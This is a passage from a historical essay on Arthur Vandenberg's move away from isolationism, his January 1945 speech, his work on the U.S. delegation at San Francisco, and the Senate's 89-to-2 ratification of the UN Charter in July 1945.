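The administration needed Republican votes, and in January 1945 Time called Vandenberg the party's "No. 1" spokesman on foreign affairs. He had just become chairman of the Senate Republican Conference, the organization of all the party's senators. Of the eight Republicans on the Foreign Relations Committee, only Hiram Johnson and Arthur Capper ranked above him.

Warren Austin also sat on the committee and agreed with the administration more often, but everyone expected his support, so it did little to persuade doubtful Republicans. Vandenberg's support was more persuasive because he had opposed Roosevelt for years, and the two men disliked each other. When George VI visited Washington before the war, Roosevelt introduced Vandenberg to him as "the man who thinks he's going to succeed me", and added that Vandenberg wouldn't.

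Dean Acheson, writing in American Heritage, thought Vandenberg's isolationist past was an asset that he carefully preserved. He stayed on good terms with Robert Taft, Styles Bridges and Kenneth Wherry of Nebraska, who were more skeptical of commitments abroad. Taft accepted him as the party's voice on foreign policy, and in return Vandenberg left domestic policy largely to Taft. But Acheson was describing the whole period from 1943 to 1951, and Vandenberg gained some of this authority after the speech.

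According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sen. Arthur Vandenberg's Conversion to Internationalism*, his example helped persuade other Republicans to follow. That is plausible, but the article names none of them, and most Republican senators had already endorsed an international organization in principle in November 1943. Vandenberg's example probably mattered more for the next step, which was supporting an actual treaty.

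### From the League to Lend-Lease

Vandenberg was a harness maker's son from Grand Rapids, Michigan, who became editor of the Grand Rapids Herald at 21. His first position on an international organization was closer to Lodge's than to the irreconcilables'. In a talk on his biography *Arthur Vandenberg*, Hendrik Meijer (2017) says Vandenberg sought a compromise on the League in 1919, supplying Lodge with arguments while trying to get Wilson to accept changes. Jon Lauck, who reviewed the book, puts more weight on the speech against the League that Vandenberg wrote for Warren Harding's 1920 campaign, which Harding delivered word for word.

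Michigan's governor appointed Vandenberg to a vacant Senate seat in 1928. By then he shared the widespread view that the First World War had achieved little for the lives and money lost. In 1934 he and Gerald Nye took up the argument that arms manufacturers had drawn the country into that war for profit. Later in the decade he championed the neutrality acts, which restricted arms sales and other trade with countries at war and gave the president little discretion in applying them.

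In 1939 Roosevelt asked Congress to repeal the arms embargo so that Britain and France could buy American weapons. A reporter told Meijer that about half a dozen isolationist senators from both parties, including Burton Wheeler, met in Vandenberg's apartment to plan their resistance. Congress repealed the embargo that November. Vandenberg lost again in 1941, when he fought Lend-Lease, the law that let Roosevelt supply weapons to countries at war with Germany without immediate payment.

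These defeats also hurt Vandenberg's presidential prospects. Many people had expected him to win the Republican nomination in 1940, but after war broke out in Europe, Wendell Willkie, who was much closer to Roosevelt on foreign policy, overtook both him and Taft.

### Pearl Harbor and the search for terms

Vandenberg later wrote that the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor "ended isolationism for any realist". Acheson calls these words hindsight. Meijer also doubts them, and points out that Vandenberg had always wanted to write a life of Saint Paul and liked that kind of conversion story.

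Some writers go further and deny that Pearl Harbor changed Vandenberg at all. History News Network's *When Nasty Men Make Great Statesmen* cites his complaints about "Roosevelt's private war" and his claim that American diplomacy had driven Japan "needlessly into hostilities". These remarks are good evidence that he still distrusted the president but weaker evidence that he was still an isolationist, because he could have believed that Roosevelt had provoked Japan and also concluded that the United States could no longer stay out of other countries' wars.

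The evidence is much clearer from 1943, when he helped rewrite the relief agreement, brokered the Mackinac declaration and introduced his own resolution with Wallace White. He was looking for a "middle ground" between people who would "cheerfully give America away" and people who wanted a total isolation that had become impossible (quoted in Novak, *A Strategy for Winning the Cold War*).

Meijer thinks Vandenberg took the lead on a postwar organization at Mackinac because Roosevelt was keeping Democrats from making statements about one. This gives Vandenberg slightly too much credit, since the B2H2 senators and Fulbright had already offered their resolutions. But what he signed and voted for makes it hard to call him an isolationist after 1943.

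His remaining objection concerned the peace itself. In his "blank check" letter of May 1944, he had refused to promise American support for borders nobody had seen. That winter the borders began to look worse. On 15 December, Winston Churchill defended Stalin's plan to partition Poland and Britain's armed intervention in Greece. A few days later, Roosevelt seemed to dismiss the Atlantic Charter at a press conference as less than a formal document. According to Novak, Vandenberg feared that Roosevelt would make a damaging deal with Stalin at the coming Yalta conference.

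Democrats were uneasy too. On the day Vandenberg spoke, Allen Ellender, a Louisiana Democrat, asked the Senate to condemn military blocs formed without the approval of a world organization. In an accompanying statement, he accused Britain of dictating to the Greeks by force.

### The argument of 10 January

Vandenberg began the speech, printed in the Congressional Record (1945), by complaining that Moscow and London announced their war aims whenever they liked, while the United States had become "the only silent partner in this grand alliance". Churchill had told Parliament that the Americans would make their own statement "when the time comes". Vandenberg asked whether that time had not already come. He wanted "honest candor" from Washington toward its allies and its own citizens, and thought Americans could disagree openly with their allies without breaking up the alliance.

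He then said the government should candidly restate the aims of the Atlantic Charter: no territorial gains for the victors, no border changes against the wishes of the people concerned, and the return of self-government to countries that had lost it. He called Roosevelt's remarks to the press "almost jocular, and even cynical". But he also quoted the president's annual message of 6 January, which had reaffirmed the Charter's principles, and agreed with much of it.

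He next argued that the Allies had to choose between each looking after its own security and all protecting one another. A country that grabbed territory for its own protection, he said, could not also expect the others to guarantee the peace. He applied this to the United States as well. He still believed in self-reliance and a strong national defense, but he said modern weapons meant that the oceans no longer protected the country, and no nation could "immunize itself by its own exclusive action".

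He therefore wanted "maximum American cooperation" to make the basic idea of Dumbarton Oaks succeed, provided that this cooperation was consistent with legitimate American self-interest, constitutional process, and "collateral events which warrant it". The first two conditions came almost directly from his 1943 resolution with White. The third let him judge the organization by how the Allies behaved in the meantime.

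### A treaty against Germany and Japan

Vandenberg then turned to the Soviet Union. Stalin appeared to want a ring of controlled states along his border, and said this was because he feared another German invasion. Vandenberg called this fear perfectly understandable, but asked whether collective security would not protect the Soviet Union better than a circle of unwilling neighbors. He admitted that the Soviets could fairly reply that the United States had walked away from the last peace organization, and ask, "How can you expect us to rely on an enigma?"

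Vandenberg proposed to remove that excuse with a "hard-and-fast treaty" to keep Germany and Japan disarmed, by force if necessary. The major Allies would sign it at once, without waiting for the design of the new organization or the final peace terms. The president could then use troops to enforce it without going back to Congress. Vandenberg compared such an operation to the war already under way, in which Congress did not vote on battle plans.

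The treaty would also test Soviet intentions. If fear of Germany was the real motive for seizing territory, an American guarantee would remove that motive. If the seizures continued, the Allies could "judge accurately" whether they had found the real problem. This argument is clever because it works whether or not Stalin was sincere. But Vandenberg did not make the guarantee conditional on Soviet withdrawal, so Stalin could have accepted the treaty and kept the buffer states too.

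Finally, he asked that all wartime political decisions remain temporary, and that the new organization have the power to review injustices in the peace settlement. He said this would "at least partially nullify" the blank-check argument, which he had made himself. He was willing to help keep the peace but not to permanently guarantee "the spoils of an unjust peace". He also wanted the Allies to tell ordinary Germans and Japanese that the consequences for them would be less severe if they surrendered early.

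Vandenberg had changed his position considerably on two points since he spoke to Hull's committee the year before, and had left a third open.

| Question | Vandenberg in 1944 | Vandenberg on 10 January 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the United States join before it knows the peace terms? | No | Less objectionable if the organization can review the terms later |
| Who sends troops against Germany or Japan? | No separate proposal | The president, without asking Congress |
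| Who sends troops against anyone else? | Congress must approve a war | To be decided later |

Vandenberg wanted the commander in chief to have "instant power to act" against the two defeated enemies only. He expressly left open whether that power should extend to other threats, the question on which Article X had failed. Austin noticed the distinction at once and told the Senate that policing enemies was not the same as "policing our friends and policing ourselves". History News Network quotes Vandenberg's line as though it applied to foreign threats in general.

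The limit made the proposal easier for Republicans to accept. They could give the president authority in advance against two countries that nearly every American wanted disarmed, without deciding how much authority to give him in other cases. The proposal also resembled the short four-power pact that Myron Taylor had recommended in 1943.

### Reston's advice and the Senate's reaction

Vandenberg had been a newspaperman for more than twenty years, and he routinely showed drafts of his speeches to three or four journalists. James Reston of the New York Times read this one and urged him to strengthen it, especially the proposal for a treaty. Meijer credits Reston with a big contribution but cannot say exactly how big, since the speech went through several drafts. Reston later admitted that he had once considered Vandenberg the "most pompous and prejudiced man" in the Senate.

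The section that did most to make the speech famous therefore owed something to a reporter, but that does not make it insincere. Vandenberg had to defend the idea without a script a few minutes later, when Austin asked whether the Dumbarton Oaks proposals already covered it. One clause did allow the victorious governments to act against enemy states on their own authority. Vandenberg agreed, but said the plan was only 90 percent finished and the last tenth would be the hardest. He wanted the guarantee immediately because the Allies were already taking territory.

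Austin said he was "greatly cheered" and called the speech one of the most important he had ever heard. Tom Connally was more cautious. He doubted that the Allies would agree to settle one part of the peace separately, and asked senators not to say too much before Roosevelt met Churchill and Stalin. He thought any anxiety among the Allies came from the risk that the Senate would reject another peace organization, and that approving this one would reassure them most. He feared that quarreling over Vandenberg's proposal, a smaller promise that the Senate could make sooner, would weaken confidence in the larger one.

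Time reported that Vandenberg had "crossed the aisle" and that his speech might prove to be the most important by any American during the war if it set the country on a new course. According to Meijer, Roosevelt was suspicious and rather condescending about the speech, but took fifty copies to Yalta.

Vandenberg voted for the Charter in the Senate in July, even though the Allies had still not signed the treaty. His support for the organization evidently did not depend on the treaty proposal that had made headlines.

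### Whether the speech announced a conversion

*Arthur Vandenberg Dies*, part of the U.S. Senate's official history, says Vandenberg used the speech to announce his conversion from isolationism and admit that isolationism had been the wrong course before the war. Air Force Magazine's *The Vandenberg Flip* (2015) says he seemed to be a hard-line isolationist "up until the moment he spoke".

The text of Vandenberg's January 1945 speech gives little support to the claim that he abandoned isolationism then. He never told the Senate that he had been wrong about neutrality or Lend-Lease. He said that he had always believed in self-reliance and still did, but that weapons had changed. According to the Senate's account, Pearl Harbor ended his isolationism, three years before the speech. He also helped write the Mackinac declaration and the Connally resolution in 1943, which a hard-line isolationist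 would not have done.

Connally replied the same day, before the legend of Vandenberg's conversion existed, and did not treat him as a convert. He said Vandenberg had given the subject "very assiduous attention for more than 2 years" in the Foreign Relations Committee, and he expected to have Vandenberg's vote.

This supports Acheson's recollection that the change was gradual and already "far advanced" by January 1945. Vandenberg's son took much the same view when he published his father's papers. The Spectator's *A Symbolic American* (1953) quotes him saying that his father, like the average American, had "gradually faced up to the hard realities of a changing world". Both men were fond of Vandenberg and wrote after his policies had succeeded, so they may have made the change look smoother than it was. But the votes and resolutions of 1943 and 1944 also suggest a gradual change, and they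 don't depend on anyone's memory.

It is also possible that Vandenberg did not set out to announce a conversion. He describes his own beliefs in about a paragraph of the speech and spends most of the rest telling Roosevelt what to say to the Allies, so a Republican who had never been an isolationist could have given nearly all of it. Dewey had attacked the president's secret diplomacy in October, and Vandenberg was making the same complaint more politely just before an important summit.

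This seems the best description of what he was trying to do, and it does not conflict with Acheson's account of how his views had developed. The speech became a conversion story because the public had known him for years as a leading isolationist and had not read his letters to Hull or followed the drafting of the UNRRA agreement. Many people learned from it that Vandenberg accepted collective security, though he had already accepted much of it. The gradual reading does leave out the new offers he made that day. He had found a way around his own objection about the peace terms, and he had agreed that a president could sometimes use force without a further vote.

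### What persuaded him

Wartime events caused much of Vandenberg's change of position. Pearl Harbor and the growth of air power undermined the belief that the oceans protected America, and Vandenberg heard about the air war from his nephew Hoyt, an air force general who had been an observer in Britain during the German bombing. But the war did not change every isolationist's position. Johnson, Shipstead and Wheeler lived through the same events and voted against the Connally resolution.

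Consultation explains more of the difference. Acheson remembered Vandenberg in the summer of 1943 as badly frustrated, "very much on the outside trying to look in", and suspicious because he could see nothing. Vandenberg became much easier to work with once officials showed him drafts and accepted changes. Acheson was one of those officials, so he had reason to think well of the method. Still, Vandenberg's relief when he first read Hull's plan suggests that some of his opposition had been to plans he only imagined.

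Vandenberg's Polish American constituents gave him strong reason to keep pressing about Poland, and therefore to attach conditions to any international organization, but Michigan also shared the national support for joining one. He had won in 1940 with less than 53 percent of the vote, but he did not have to run again until 1946, so he was not under immediate pressure. In 1946 a colleague told Look magazine that Vandenberg thought what the American people thought, "just a little bit earlier".

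The influence of Vandenberg's ambition is harder to measure. Even his admirers concede that he had an enormous ego, and an isolationist was unlikely to win a Republican presidential nomination after the party had chosen Willkie and Dewey. Leading the party toward cooperation could make him indispensable, a position he plainly enjoyed. Ambition also gave him a reason to move slowly, since he would have been much less useful to the administration if Taft and Bridges had stopped trusting him.

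Acheson noticed that Vandenberg would first attack a proposal, then persuade himself to support it, and finally demand a change that he could call his own. Officials called this last step "applying the trade-mark". In 1947 Vandenberg wanted a bill on aid to Greece and Turkey to say that the aid would stop if the United Nations took over the job. Acheson offered to propose the change himself, but Vandenberg insisted that it be the Vandenberg Amendment. Acheson put this down partly to vanity. Meijer thinks Vandenberg also knew which words would win votes, and quotes his answer to a colleague who asked what the words in one bill meant: "They mean different things to 10 different people."

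Vandenberg had treated the relief agreement the same way in 1943. His public support repeatedly followed a chance to change the text, so the explanation that best fits the timing is that he was consulted and got terms he could claim credit for. Consultation and concessions probably would not have won him over before Pearl Harbor. In January 1945 he still wanted one change to the Dumbarton Oaks plan, a power to review unjust settlements, and he took that demand to San Francisco.

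## Both parties in the San Francisco delegation, 1945

At San Francisco, Vandenberg could press for a review of unjust settlements because Roosevelt had made him one of the American negotiators. Wilson had taken no senators to Paris. Roosevelt approved a list of eight delegates on 11 February 1945, while still at Yalta, and the White House (1945) released the names two days later.

| Delegate | Party | Position |
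|---|---|---|
| Edward Stettinius | Democrat | Secretary of state, chairman of the delegation |
| Cordell Hull | Democrat | Former secretary of state, senior adviser |
| Tom Connally | Democrat, Texas | Chairman, Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| Arthur Vandenberg | Republican, Michigan | Member, Senate Foreign Relations Committee |
| Sol Bloom | Democrat, New York | Chairman, House Foreign Affairs Committee |
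| Charles Eaton | Republican, New Jersey | Senior Republican, House Foreign Affairs Committee |
| Harold Stassen | Republican, Minnesota | Navy commander and former governor |
| Virginia Gildersleeve | No party role | Dean of Barnard College in New York |

Half the delegates sat in Congress, one from each party in each chamber. Connally and Bloom chaired the committees that would handle the Charter and any legislation it required. Roosevelt followed seniority in choosing three of these four members, but picked Vandenberg over the more senior Hiram Johnson and Arthur Capper. Of the other delegates, Hull had long-standing friends in Congress and the rest had followings outside it. Hull was too ill to take an active part and sent his advice by telephone and telegraph.

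Warren Austin had taken part in the earlier consultations but was not a delegate. Nor were Robert Taft, Robert La Follette Jr. or any of the four B2H2 senators. Leaving out supporters carried some risk. In May, Joseph Ball and Carl Hatch wrote to Stettinius about the delegation's support for seating Argentina, which many Americans considered friendly to the Nazis. According to Campbell, they called it "a cynical repudiation" of the Allied cause.

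Stassen was the Republican delegate whose selection his own party could most easily dispute. He was 37, held no party office and was a possible presidential candidate. He had also gone further than the Mackinac declaration on sovereignty. Before the conference, he said in a speech that absolute national sovereignty was dead and that the United States should delegate a limited part of its own. Time reported that he discussed the job with Republican leaders in Congress and with Thomas Dewey, then announced that he would represent the whole country and be "individually responsible" for his actions. Republicans could therefore count him as one of their delegates, but they could not instruct him.

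### Vandenberg's terms

Roosevelt had announced the eight names before formally inviting anyone, which he blamed on his late return from Yalta. The invitations did not go out until about the end of February. United Press' *Address by President Roosevelt on Yalta Conference* (1945) reports that the other delegates had indicated they would serve, but Vandenberg would not say whether he would, on the grounds that nobody had invited him.

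He then wrote to Roosevelt to find out where he would stand. Time reported that one point he wanted to clarify was his "right of free action". He accepted in early March after what he called an exchange of "cordial and satisfactory letters".

Vandenberg asked for this freedom because delegates normally follow their government's instructions, and he did not want to argue in San Francisco for a text he might oppose in the Senate. He was in a strong position to ask, since Roosevelt had already made the list of delegates public, and it would have had no Republican senator if Vandenberg had declined to serve. His freedom was still limited, because the president had to approve any changes the delegation recommended to the Dumbarton Oaks proposals.

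Vandenberg began using this freedom before the conference opened. On 5 March he complained publicly that the proposals mentioned justice only in connection with the international court, and he promised amendments. Stettinius expected the delegation to accept references to justice and international law. China had in effect proposed them too, and the Charter's first article contains them. This concession was easy to make because the words gave the organization no new powers and obliged no government to do anything specific.

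### A new president

The delegation held twelve meetings in Washington between 13 March and 18 April, going through the proposals chapter by chapter. Roosevelt died on 12 April, less than two weeks before the conference was to open. Within an hour of taking the oath, Harry Truman announced that the conference would go ahead.

Stettinius briefed Truman, the new president, the next day. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Truman* (1945), he wrote that the delegation would recommend few changes of substance and asked Truman to meet its members early the following week. The delegation had not yet considered Vandenberg's proposal to let the organization review treaties.

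Truman met the delegates on 17 April, the last day the full delegation would be in Washington. The Truman Library's photograph *President Harry S. Truman with American Delegation to the United Nations Conference* (1945) shows him with seven of the eight delegates, all except Hull. That morning the delegates had discussed American control of Pacific islands with the secretaries of war and the navy, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Eleventh Meeting (Executive Session) of the United States Delegation* (1945).

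Truman kept Roosevelt's delegation as it was. He had been a senator until January, so Connally and Vandenberg were recent colleagues. Roosevelt had named the Republican delegates publicly two months earlier, and Truman had little reason to start again. If their place had depended on Roosevelt's personal favor, his death could have reopened the question of who would go.

### Self-defense and regional pacts

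The legislators' most important dispute at San Francisco concerned the Western Hemisphere. Under the Dumbarton Oaks proposals, a regional organization needed the Security Council's permission to use force, and any of the five permanent members could veto the request. In March 1945, in Mexico City, the American republics had adopted the Act of Chapultepec, which treated an attack on one of them as an attack on all. The two plans could conflict because a Soviet veto, for example, might stop the American states from acting together against an aggressor in South America.

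On 4 May the conference's sponsors agreed to exempt the Soviet Union's treaties against Germany from the Council's control, but made no exception for the American republics. Latin American delegates were furious. Alberto Lleras Camargo, the Colombian foreign minister, warned that rivals in any South American dispute would each look for a patron among the permanent members.

Nelson Rockefeller, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, told Vandenberg about this over dinner on 5 May. Vandenberg then wrote to Stettinius demanding an exception for the hemisphere until the governing board of the Pan-American Union, the republics' existing organization, agreed to hand the Union's security role to the United Nations. He said that undermining the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy since 1823 of keeping outside powers from intervening in the Americas, would be "a threat to the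 confirmation of the entire San Francisco Charter" by the Senate.

According to Campbell, the letter angered Stettinius, who suspected Rockefeller of drafting it. But Stettinius needed Vandenberg to bring in Republican votes, and he remembered that senators had attacked the League Covenant in 1919 for protecting the Monroe Doctrine too weakly. He put the question to the full delegation on 7 May.

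John Foster Dulles, Vandenberg's own adviser, disagreed with him. He thought the Soviet Union would accept an American exception and then use it to shut the United States out of Europe. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department's main expert on the proposals, expected many demands for other exceptions. On the other side, the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Third Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that Secretary of War Henry Stimson wanted the United States to be able to act in the hemisphere free of the veto, even if the Soviet Union objected at first. Vandenberg said he wanted the exception only until the new organization had proved reliable, and that he would fight for the Soviet Union's right to the same privilege.

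The solution was to write a right of self-defense into the Charter. Stassen had said on 4 May that every country already had this right. Vandenberg was wary of stating it explicitly, because doing so might encourage countries to ignore the organization and rely on their own power. When Dulles argued on 8 May that self-defense already protected the Monroe Doctrine, Vandenberg objected that this made every state a law unto itself.

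Two days later Stassen brought a written text, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Fifth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945). Under its first clause, nothing in the Charter would take away the "inherent right of self-defense" against a country that violated the Charter. A second clause recognized the principles of the Monroe Doctrine and the Act of Chapultepec. Vandenberg represented the United States on the conference committee for regional arrangements, where Lleras Camargo had just made what Vandenberg called "a humdinger of a speech". He needed an answer quickly because he had told the committee to expect a concrete suggestion by about Monday.

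The delegates spent much of Saturday 12 May redrafting the text. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) describe the British as shocked by the idea that a country could defend itself outside its own territory. Dulles suggested protecting only existing regional arrangements, so that new groups would need the Council's approval. Stassen replied that the United States could not shut others out after securing its own advantage. The delegates then approved a draft unanimously, and Stettinius telephoned Truman to read it to him.

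That draft still named the Act of Chapultepec. Other countries complained that the wording gave the American republics a freedom to act together that the rest of the world lacked, according to Papers Past's *Knotty Problem*. Negotiators dropped the reference after further talks with the Soviet Union and the other great powers. Article 51 of the Charter instead protects every member's "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence" after an armed attack, until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Members must immediately report any action they take in self-defence to the Council.

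The delegates knew the risks of this. Hull sent word that the United States was veering away from a strong international organization. The Navy Department accepted the text as the best available deal but feared that it would encourage alliances elsewhere. Connally remarked that any country unhappy with the Council's speed could say "here we go in a bloc". Pasvolsky answered that the problem was worse than that, because a great power could veto action by the Council and then act with its own group. He saw no way to avoid this. The North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO four years later, relied on Article 51.

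Campbell thinks the Article 51 formula did much to defeat the original plan for a universal organization. This is somewhat harsh on the drafters, since the veto had already made collective action against a great power unlikely. Without Article 51, countries facing such a veto would probably have defended one another anyway, in violation of the Charter.

Vandenberg had asked for an exception but got a general right, which he had at first thought dangerous. The wording came mainly from Stassen, Dulles and the State Department's experts. Vandenberg's letter forced Stettinius to reopen the question, but he was not the only source of pressure. The War Department wanted much the same result, and a report in Papers Past pointed out that the Latin American countries had a bloc of twenty votes.

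### Domestic affairs and the word "educational"

Senators had also worried in 1919 that an international body might interfere with American laws, such as those on immigration and tariffs. The Dumbarton Oaks proposals gave such laws limited protection, because the clause on domestic affairs applied only to the rules for settling disputes peacefully and so did not cover the organization's economic and social work.

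The U.S. State Department's *List of papers*, an index to the conference records, shows how the domestic jurisdiction clause moved within the draft Charter. On 18 April the delegation discussed it as part of the chapter on disputes. By 4 May the four sponsoring powers were discussing it among the organization's general principles, where it would limit everything the organization did. It became Article 2(7), under which nothing in the Charter authorizes the United Nations to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The only exception is for enforcement measures against threats to the peace.

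The concession reassured senators, but it also made the Charter vaguer. The earlier clause had covered matters "solely" domestic under international law. The new one covered matters "essentially" domestic, without mentioning international law or specifying who would decide which matters qualified. Any government could now use the clause to resist criticism of how it treated its own people. That included the United States, whose Southern states still enforced racial segregation.

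A discussion about schools on 12 May shows why the clause was useful in Congress. Haiti and several other countries wanted the Charter to mention "educational" as well as cultural cooperation. Gildersleeve had been keeping the word out because she thought it would cause trouble in Congress. Vandenberg reminded the delegation that the Senate had not approved UNRRA until it was sure the agency would have no control over American education. But he said he would accept the word if the Charter explicitly protected domestic jurisdiction, and Dulles replied that it already did.

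The final Charter mentions educational cooperation, so the protection in Article 2(7) seems to have made it easier for the United States to accept a wider role for the organization, though the clause also weakened that role. A charter that gave the organization fewer functions but lacked the clause might have alarmed senators more.

### Unjust settlements

Vandenberg also pursued the demand he had made in his January speech for a power to review unjust peace terms. His proposal covered treaties and earlier international obligations. The delegation took it up on 16 April and again on 3 May.

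A power to revise treaties was harder to negotiate than the references to justice because it could unsettle any border, including the new ones in eastern Europe that the Soviet Union wanted others to accept. The four sponsors could not agree on a text before the deadline for amendments, so the United States submitted its own version. Treaty revision was still an open question on 1 June, according to the list of papers.

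The result was Article 14, which lets the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, recommend measures for the "peaceful adjustment of any situation, regardless of origin" if it thinks the situation is likely to harm friendly relations among nations. The article does not mention treaties, but "regardless of origin" could cover a situation created by a treaty.

Vandenberg settled for much less than he wanted. The Assembly can only recommend a change, and Article 12 bars it from making recommendations on a dispute that the Security Council is dealing with, unless the Council asks. This power could not make Stalin give up territory in Poland, but it let Vandenberg tell Polish Americans and doubtful Republicans that the Charter did not freeze the postwar borders. The Soviet Union gave up little, since it could ignore a recommendation.

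### The Senate as a bargaining argument

Time magazine found the delegation "surprisingly harmonious", although Vandenberg and Connally kept reminding everyone that the Senate would have the final say. Connally otherwise played a minor role. Time reported that even State Department officials who disliked Vandenberg admitted he was "ceasing to be unhelpful".

A senator's warning about the Senate carried weight because the other delegates could not easily check it. Vandenberg had not polled his colleagues about the Monroe Doctrine before he wrote to Stettinius, but he knew them better than anyone at the State Department did, and all the delegates remembered that the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations. If Stettinius rejected the warning, he would be risking the whole Charter on his own guess about the votes.

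Delegates who were not senators also learned to cite the Senate's likely objections, as Gildersleeve did over the word "educational". These predictions were sometimes guesses and could be wrong. Vandenberg told the delegation on 12 May that "two-thirds of the Senate would be hunting" for the ideas of Henry Wallace, the liberal former vice president, in the clauses on living standards. The Charter still commits the United Nations to promoting higher standards of living and full employment.

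Vandenberg also lost an argument about the Economic and Social Council. He wanted to remove its power to make recommendations because he feared it might criticize a particular country, but Article 62 lets it make recommendations to the organization's members. The warning about the Senate worked best when other people wanted the same change for their own reasons, as the Latin Americans and the War Department did with regional defense. It was less effective when Vandenberg mainly wanted different wording.

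Most of this bargaining took place among the Americans. With foreign governments, the delegates could rely on the fact that the organization would achieve little without the United States. Connally said on 12 May that the other countries needed the Americans as badly as the Americans needed them.

### Forty-two organizations

The State Department also invited 42 private organizations to send consultants to San Francisco. The organizations included the two main labor federations, the Chamber of Commerce, the American Bar Association, the American Legion, the National Education Association, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and church, farm and women's groups. The plan, which the delegation had considered on 23 March, extended the department's publicity campaign of the previous autumn, but the groups could now comment while the text was still changing.

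The consultants had access to the American delegates but no vote, and the conference did not admit them to its committee meetings. Archibald MacLeish, an assistant secretary of state, looked after the consultants, whom Time called "a restless horde". Stettinius and other officials briefed them and heard their proposals. On 5 May, during the quarrel over who should represent Poland, Stettinius asked them to stay calm and concentrate on getting an organization founded.

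Some of the consultants' requests reached the Charter. Several consultants pressed for a commission on human rights, and Article 68 requires the Economic and Social Council to set one up. Article 71 lets the council consult private organizations, which gave groups like theirs a permanent role similar to the one they had at San Francisco. The consultants deserve only part of the credit, because other governments and the delegates also wanted stronger language on human rights.

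The consultants probably had more effect on the Senate than on the Charter's text. A consultant who had argued with Stettinius in person could go home and tell a labor federation or a church council what the delegation had accepted and why it had refused the rest. Those organizations had members in every state, so a senator who opposed the Charter would have to explain himself to groups that usually agreed on very little.

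### Whether delegates could still judge the treaty

One serious objection to putting legislators in a delegation is that senators who help negotiate a text end up judging their own work. George Hoar, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, complained about this when President McKinley appointed senators to negotiate with Spain in 1898.

The minutes partly support the objection. Vandenberg had insisted on his freedom of action in March. By 12 May he had voted for the self-defense text along with everyone else, and he offered to tell reporters that the delegation was "completely united in its desire to find a formula". That was accurate but left out the previous week's arguments. Stassen had just warned his colleagues that outsiders were trying to split them, and Stettinius had assured the press that there was no split. In this group, a delegate who saved his objections for the Senate would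 have seemed disloyal.

Having Connally and Vandenberg on the delegation affected more than their two votes in the Senate. They were the senators best placed to find faults in the text, and now they would be defending it. Other senators had not seen the delegation's minutes, so they could not know which of its doubts had gone unanswered. Hull, Pasvolsky and the Navy Department had privately warned about Article 51.

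Had Vandenberg and Connally not joined the delegation, they would have had to judge a finished text, as senators had in 1919. At San Francisco, they heard the strongest arguments against each clause while they could still change it, and they knew what the other governments had refused. The other 94 senators had taken no part in the negotiations and had no obligation to the delegation. They could question the two delegates about the text, attach reservations or vote no.

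The loss of independence was therefore limited, and most serious in the Foreign Relations Committee. The administration could have reduced it by giving Austin or another senator the delegation's records without making him a delegate. It did something like this on a small scale. One announcement to the delegation on 10 May was about keeping Pat McCarran, a Nevada Democrat who was not a delegate, informed of developments.

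## The Senate vote on the Charter and the law that followed, 1945

Connally and Vandenberg returned from San Francisco to defend the Charter before the 94 senators who had not helped negotiate it, and both reported to the Senate in the last days of June. Vandenberg called the General Assembly "the town meeting of the world", according to a radio talk by Joseph O'Mahoney, a Wyoming Democrat, printed in the Congressional Record. On 2 July, six days after the signing, Truman presented the Charter to the Senate in person. O'Mahoney had been in the chamber when Wilson presented the Treaty of Versailles in July 1919, and remembered "frigid faces" among the senators.

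In his speech, published by the Truman Library (1945), Truman warned senators against amendments by telling them the choice was "between this Charter and no Charter at all". He also gave Congress some of the credit, saying that the Connally resolution had "contained the essence of this Charter". The Foreign Relations Committee had copied the passage he quoted from the Moscow declaration in November 1943, so he was partly crediting the Senate with the administration's own words. Quoting it was still shrewd, because 85 senators had voted for the resolution.

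The Senate Foreign Relations Committee held hearings from 9 to 13 July, according to its published record, *Charter of the United Nations* (1945). Stettinius explained the Charter and defended its most disputed provisions. Midway through the week, The Spectator's *The United States and the Charter* (1945) called a two-thirds majority probable. A San Francisco Chronicle column in the Congressional Record reports that everyone who asked to speak, for or against, was heard, and that the committee backed the Charter by 20 to 1. In 1919, the committee's majority had recommended 45 amendments to the Treaty of Versailles.

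The full Senate began its debate on 23 July. Connally asked for a vote that "will be heard around the world", according to the Evening Post's *World Charter* (1945). By then few people expected a close result. Turner (1996), in *Truman, Korea, and the Constitution*, cites Gallup polls in which the share of people who said the country should join a world organization with police power rose from 26 percent in 1937 to 59 percent in 1942 and 81 percent in April 1945. But Raymond Willis, an Indiana Republican, told the Senate that only about 30 percent of Americans in a recent poll thought the Charter would prevent war.

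### 89 to 2

The Senate approved the Charter on 28 July by 89 votes to 2. A two-thirds majority required 61 votes, so the Charter had 28 to spare. According to the Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945), 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and the Progressive Robert La Follette Jr. voted in favor. The Democratic votes alone would have been eight short of two-thirds.

Colleagues announced that four of the five absent senators would have voted yes and the fifth, Hiram Johnson, would have voted no. Johnson, who died nine days after the vote, had arranged a pair, in which absent senators on opposite sides cancel each other out. A treaty needs two yes votes for every no, so he was paired with two supporters, Clyde Reed of Kansas and John Thomas of Idaho. If all 96 senators had voted, the result would have been 93 to 3.

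Republicans William Langer of North Dakota and Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota cast the two votes against the Charter. Both had voted against the Connally resolution in 1943, as had Johnson. Of the other two senators who voted against that resolution, Burton Wheeler now voted for the Charter and Robert Reynolds had left the Senate. La Follette, who had recorded his opposition in 1943, also voted for the Charter.

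Langer said he had promised North Dakota's parents never to send their sons to fight in Europe. He thought the Charter would perpetuate war and help keep millions of people "from Poland to India" in subjection. He also wanted to wait until the eleven million Americans in uniform could give their opinion. On the great-power veto, he quoted Styles Bridges, who voted for the Charter but had complained earlier that day that the framers of the Constitution would never have let a few states overrule the rest.

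The resolution of ratification was a single sentence with no reservations, so no other government had to accept new terms.

### What the Charter left for later

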